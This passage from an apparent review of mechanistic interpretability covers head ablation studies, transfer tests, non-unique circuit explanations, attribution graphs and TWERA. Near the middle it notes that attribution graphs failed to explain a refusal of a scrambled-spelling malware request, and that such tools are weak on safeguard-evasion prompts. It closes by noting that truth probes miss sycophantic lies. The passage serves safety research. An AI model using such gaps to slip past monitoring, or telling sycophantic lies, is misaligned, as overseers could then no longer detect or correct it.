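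"The circuit for addition" usually means the components that a particular method ranked highly on a particular set of prompts, although the phrase suggests a single set that the model uses for every sum. If the components are heads and MLP blocks, much of the same list could also be called "the circuit for science questions". A list of neurons is more specific to addition but leaves out most of what the method selects on any one sum. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also found that different wordings of a single task can produce circuits that fail on each other's sentences. A comparative claim is easier to defend, such as that removing certain components harms performance on addition much more than on other tasks.

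### Heads that matter for one ability

Some heads do pass that comparative test. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed random sets of heads from six Llama and Qwen models, measured accuracy each time, and fitted

accuracy ≈ β₀ + Σ_j r_j x_j,

where β₀ is the accuracy with no head removed, r_j is 1 if head j was removed and 0 otherwise, and x_j is the estimated effect of removing it. The fit penalizes the sizes of the x_j, which drives most of them to zero, and the most negative values identify the heads that matter. Because each run tests many heads at once, 100 runs can be enough for a model with 1,024 heads.

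In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the top five mathematics heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 60.5 points, but lowered the average on four general benchmarks by only 1 point. The heads also mattered on data not used to find them. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing five heads found on GSM8K lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and removing five found on arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, accounted for most of the effect on GSM8K. An earlier study of arithmetic found that these two attend to the first and second number in a sum.

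Bair and colleagues left out what they call universal heads, whose removal damages many abilities. Removing one of these, L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B, lowers scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. Leaving out such heads helps reconcile their results with Li and Subramani's, because a few heads can matter mainly for mathematics even though mathematics also depends on many general-purpose components. The mathematics heads are also far from a complete circuit, since the model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others.

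### Four kinds of evidence for a head's role

Removing a head can show that mathematics depends on it, but not what the head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, began with a similar search and then distinguished four kinds of evidence:

- Necessity: removing the head damages the task.
- Readability: a probe can tell from the head's output which task or operation the prompt asks for.
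- Repair: after an ablation, restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's operation there.

Researchers often assign a role based on the first three. Quirke tested whether the fourth follows from them in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, number properties, dates and times.

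The results in Qwen looked promising for questions about what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these questions, and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind. Probes could decode task information from the heads' outputs. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring its output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired 6%. The head therefore acts while the model processes the question.

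Suppose the first prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 4:00 and the second for the time 3 hours before 4:00. If L0H0 carries the instruction to add, moving its output from the first prompt to the second should make 7:00 more likely. In tests of this kind, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making the answer about 3.4 times as probable. It rose by more, 1.338 nats (about 3.8 times as probable), in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so there was no new operation to transfer.

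The patch also made impossible answers more likely, so it seems to carry general information about the first prompt. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, which can only mix the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Without the control, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like good evidence that L0H0 carries addition.

Other heads with good repair scores did no better:

| Questions | Head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the first prompt's answer after transfer |
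|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of numbers | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 nats |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 nats |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 nats |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 nats |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 nats |

L8H1 is the only head in the table with a noticeable rise. Its patch shifted the balance between the two prompts' answers by 0.236 nats, but a control that required the same comparison shifted it by 0.279. Readability was also weak evidence, because random heads from the same layers were at least as readable as the selected ones.

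Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Each type had 25 questions, all from fixed templates, and most of the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals.

A more serious problem is that the test might miss a state that does carry an operation. Quirke checked this with function vectors, which other researchers had shown to transfer between prompts. Adding one in Qwen raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The head tests all used prompts with an explicit request.

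The other check used small transformers trained to add and subtract single digits. In one of three seeds, the model developed a compact state for the operation. Changing that state made the model switch operations 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random change of the same size. The models from the other two seeds developed no strong state of this kind, so they could not be used as a check. The one success is weak evidence about heads in large models because the state was in the residual stream of a toy model.

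Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that the heads carry an operation. Transfer is a stricter test than many role claims require, because other heads can still read the word "before" in the second prompt and could outweigh a head that does carry "add". But the test is not impossibly strict. L13H7's number direction worked in both English and Spanish, which is closer to transfer than anything in Quirke's table, although Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not use the same controls.

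### Many explanations for one small network

Even if a role passes all four tests, other roles might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They trained networks small enough that they could search exhaustively for alternative explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

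They first looked for circuits and then for interpretations of them. Of all the possible parts of the network, 85 computed XOR perfectly without the rest. For each one, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate by choosing which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. A made-up neuron that adds up its inputs shows why this can have several answers:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
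|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cutoff at 0.5 (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cutoff at 1.5 (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An interpretation of a circuit is valid only if the gates of all its neurons are compatible. The circuits still had an average of 536 valid interpretations.

They then started from algorithms instead. XOR can be computed in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For each candidate algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, so that changing those neurons had exactly the effect expected under that algorithm. Both of the algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 matches to different parts of the network.

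As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. A language model is both much larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't predict from these two opposing trends how many interpretations it would have.

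### Claims that survive without uniqueness

The counts overstate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A circuit that works perfectly will often still work with a superfluous connection added, and that version counts as a second circuit. But the two XOR algorithms are different, and both passed the test that should have chosen between them.

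This means we can't claim that the network uses one of these algorithms and not the other unless a further test distinguishes them. Claims about the effects of an intervention still hold. If replacing a head's output changes "is" to "are", that remains true even if other circuits could also produce "are".

Role labels lie between these two kinds of claim, because they usually go beyond what anyone has measured. Calling the neuron in the table an OR gate is no better supported than calling it an AND gate. A better description is that it adds up its inputs, and the ambiguity arises only because the explanation has to consist of logic gates. A head's label can be ambiguous in the same way if the experiment allows only a few possible roles. "Raises the score of plural verbs after plural subjects" is a safer description than "the agreement head", which also implies that the head has no other job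 and that no other head does the same job.

In larger models, some of the non-uniqueness seems harmless. Méloux and colleagues asked whether non-uniqueness persists beyond toy models. Makou and colleagues conclude from the interchangeable circuits in their copying task that it does, but that the circuits differ in their connections and not in what they compute. Mahale found the opposite in GPT-2 small, where the circuits' behavior agreed barely better than chance. However, a third of those circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges and may be too incomplete to do the task.

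Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough to predict or control behavior. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Uniqueness does matter for some kinds of control, however, such as removing an ability by disabling its circuit, which requires knowing that no other circuit can take over. In GPT-2 small, backup heads partly took over when the name movers were disabled.

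## From the explanation of one prompt to an explanation of the model

Most of the circuits described so far are specific to a task, and researchers found them by comparing many prompts of the same kind. An attribution graph instead traces how a model arrives at its next token on a single prompt. Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes and evaluates the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Because the graphs are unusually detailed, they are a good case for asking whether explanations of single prompts can add up to an explanation of the model.

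### Building an attribution graph

The nodes of a graph are mostly learned features. To get them, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates all the model's MLP blocks at once. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reconstructed output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual vector at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

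a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k,

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Substituting these reconstructions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, so the easiest tokens were excluded.)

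That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. To each reconstructed MLP output, they add a constant error term equal to its difference from the real output. They also fix the attention patterns and layer normalization scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up the whole difference even if the dictionary were useless.

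Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "Dallas", it multiplies whatever it copies from there by 0.7, and a feature twice as active contributes twice as much. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the fixed heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. With made-up numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive the following:

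| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error term | | | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

From this graph one would predict that removing the "Texas" feature halves the input.

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent. They then manually group features with similar roles. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images, and it also relies on human judgment, using experts to derive the final circuit.

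### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin". The other is a shortcut, with direct edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

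The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku, and they chose the labels and groups before they saw the results. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and led the model to name other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model no longer named a capital.

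They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Quirke's attention heads failed this kind of transfer test, which is harder to pass by accident than an ablation. General damage to the model might stop it from answering "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento".

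The swap shows that the model can use an intermediate step, but not how much of its normal confidence in "Austin" comes from that step rather than the shortcut. The step does not seem unique to Haiku. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a similar graph for Gemma 2 2B, with the same "Texas" step and the same kind of shortcut.

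### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples success cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Haiku, so the success rate on ordinary prompts could be higher or lower.

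Some graphs fail because of the error terms, which appear as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops there. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find what triggered the refusal. They point out that the transcoder reconstructs typical text better than unusual prompts like this one. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual too, so the method is likely to be weakest on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

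Other graphs fail because the attention patterns are fixed. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. But induction heads have to find the earlier "Sally" before they can copy it, and the graph doesn't show how they find it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods explained this case better.

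Inactive features can also help explain a model's output, but the graph includes only active ones. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are active by default unless features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, the explanation may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but researchers have to suspect what is missing before they can choose such a pair.

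The intervention tests are also less independent than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed during these tests, which nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects match the graph. Only effects that pass through other features, especially effects on the answer, really test the graph. The researchers also usually change several features together and report the range of layers where the effect is largest. On 20 prompts, they tested features one at a time and compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with the actual effect of ablating it. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is useful for choosing which features to test, but the tests are still necessary.

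### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap about attention four months later. They split a head's attention score, before softmax, into contributions from pairs of features. If SAE features with directions d_i and activations a_i make up the residual vector at the current position, and features with directions e_j and activations b_j make up the one it might attend to, the score is

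Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_j) + terms for biases and errors.

Each term in the double sum measures how much one pair of features increases or decreases attention. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs, and Kamath and colleagues examine those with the largest terms.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. After Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". They needed to change so many heads partly because later heads took over from the ones they had changed. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many were enough.

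In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, certain heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a different option changed Haiku's choice. It remained unclear how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other positions. The method also doesn't directly explain competition between positions, in which a head may attend to one word because every other word scored lower.

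*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the shared query-key space into a few interpretable components instead of using a dictionary. Both approaches can make an attention score easier to understand, but neither alone shows what a head does on other text.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *HeadVis* by looking at heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad range of text. None of the strongest examples for the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find and copy whatever content earlier layers have marked as relevant, for instance in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behavior, but say they have no description of it precise enough to test.

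Another head was known to help track the width of a line of text. It also connects the pieces of long words and connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Explanations of single examples suggested that it connected the tokens of all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that none of the individual explanations had indicated.

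### A trace and an algorithm

Lindsey and colleagues' joint review compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, which records one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model computes x + y for any two numbers.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already studied in another way. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model, chose influential features from the graph for 1711, and measured what these features did for about 100 starting years.

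The transcoder found many relevant features without specially designed experiments, but the features looked different from the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, which worked against the task. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones.

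A graph for 1750 would presumably contain different narrow features, and Goodfire suspects that many such features exist. The 1711 graph alone doesn't show which of its features belong to a general rule and which are special cases. Goodfire suggests that combining graphs from many prompts might help, but narrow features make this difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

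The dictionary may also split a general algorithm into special cases. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The joint review attributes this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not its geometry.

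### Weights that hold for every prompt

One might hope to avoid single prompts altogether by reading the connections between features from their weights. For two features s and t, the direct connection at the same position is the virtual weight

V_st = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t reads) · (t's encoder vector).

The virtual weight between two features is the same on every input. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights connect features with no apparent relation. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions overlap and nearly all pairs have some connection. If two features are never active together, their connection has no effect on any answer, however large its weight. Such connections are called interference. They do not appear in a graph for one prompt because the graph includes only features that are active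 on that prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues' correction is to weight each connection by how active the source is when the target is active:

TWERA = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is an average over a large sample of text and the name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Three made-up sources for the same target show what the correction gains and loses:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation when the target is active | TWERA |
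|---|---|---|---|
| Related feature | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unrelated feature | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature that keeps the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated feature disappears, as it should. The inhibiting feature also disappears, because it suppresses its target so well that the two are never active together. Virtual weights also omit connections through attention heads, which depend on where the heads attend on a given prompt.

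Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the domain to addition and used only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Most connections between these features made sense. For example, the 6-and-9 feature promoted answers that end in 5. This explains a whole task rather than one prompt, but addition is a rare case in which researchers can list every input.

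Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used TWERA to tell similar features apart. Two features responded to "green" and promoted the word. Inhibiting one changed the model's one-word answer about the color of grass from "Green" to "Red". The other was connected to features for color codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer only when the question asked for the hexadecimal code of green.

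They then gave a language model ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the passages that most activate each feature, and 0.355 when they added the tokens each feature promotes and its connections to later features. They chose groups that were hard to separate, so a poor starting score is unsurprising, but the added information improved the predictions only modestly.

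### What a global explanation would have to do

Ameisen and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as a circuit whose parts and connections are all interpretable and valid on every input, and they say that their graphs fall short of it. Such an explanation would have to predict what the model does on inputs that weren't used to build it. In their account of 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. This account predicted that suppressing the feature for either number's last digit would change the last digit of Haiku's answer, but it did not reliably predict the new digit. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

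A global explanation would also have to cover how the parts interact. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and although most pairs are never active together, no one can check the rest one by one. Collecting circuits for separate tasks would not be enough either, because circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are often not specific to their task.

Small inaccuracies can add up when an explanation has many steps. Suppose that the description of each step is right on a fixed share of prompts, and that the whole explanation is right only if every step is:

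| Each step is right on | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of prompts | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% of prompts | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% of prompts | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that nothing later makes up for a failure. If all ten steps failed on the same prompts, the explanation would still be right on 90 percent of all prompts. Parallel routes, such as the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", can also make a failed step harmless. But an error can push the next step outside its normal range and make it fail too. Faithfulness scores are different from these percentages and need not multiply in this way.

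Ameisen and colleagues observed errors growing from layer to layer. When they made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This similarity fell over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions.

Finally, one would have to show that the explanation omits nothing important. Testing helps, but detecting rare failures takes many tests. If an explanation fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test of 3,000 random prompts still has a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. This figure assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

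For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues write that a safety audit that used their present methods and found no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. For example, suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and an audit would find it a quarter of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or 7.7 percent. If the audit would find it 95 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 0.6 percent.

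### Whether a complete explanation is attainable

Ameisen and colleagues think that better replacement models will help researchers understand more of a model's behavior, perhaps gradually and perhaps through a radically different method. They list specific obstacles, and later work has reduced at least the one about attention, but removing one obstacle has tended to expose another. Luger and colleagues expect that some attention heads have a single function too complex to split into simple parts. Even the right unit of analysis would then be hard to describe.

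Cammarata, who argues that most neurons have one main meaning, claims that a complete map is easier to make than a partial one because explanations constrain each other. In a crossword, a clue may have four possible answers but only one that fits the words crossing it. Likewise, if a neuron might detect either cats or V shapes, and a later neuron uses it to recognize arrowheads, the first neuron more likely detects V shapes.

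Many explanations perfectly fitted the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, so consistency alone does not guarantee a unique map, but training the networks on more tasks reduced the number of explanations. Constraints also help only if most of the labels are right. A wrong label makes the labels around it harder to work out, and researchers can easily adjust a vague label to fit its neighbors.

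Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee that an explanation is complete. In late 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced a move away from full reverse engineering towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures progress on tasks with a checkable result, and uses the simplest method that works. An incomplete explanation can be enough to succeed on such a task, but that success may not carry over to the problem the task stands for.

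The disagreement with Anthropic's researchers is smaller than this suggests. In the joint review, Nanda and two coauthors, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, expect progress to come from a mix of methods at different levels, as in biology. They would use attribution graphs to form hypotheses and more targeted experiments to test them.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) reject the bottom-up approach more firmly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large network may be too complex for any mechanistic explanation short enough for a person to understand. They would rather work from the top down, studying how representations of whole concepts, spread over many neurons, relate to behavior and how to control them. People can often predict how a complex system will behave without tracing its smallest parts, as meteorologists do with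 the weather.

Some recent work by Anthropic's interpretability group also starts from representations. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a 2026 paper on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which causally influence the model's outputs. Starting from representations avoids having to explain every component, but the findings may still fail on unseen inputs. For example, probes for truth directions worked across many topics but failed on sycophantic lies.
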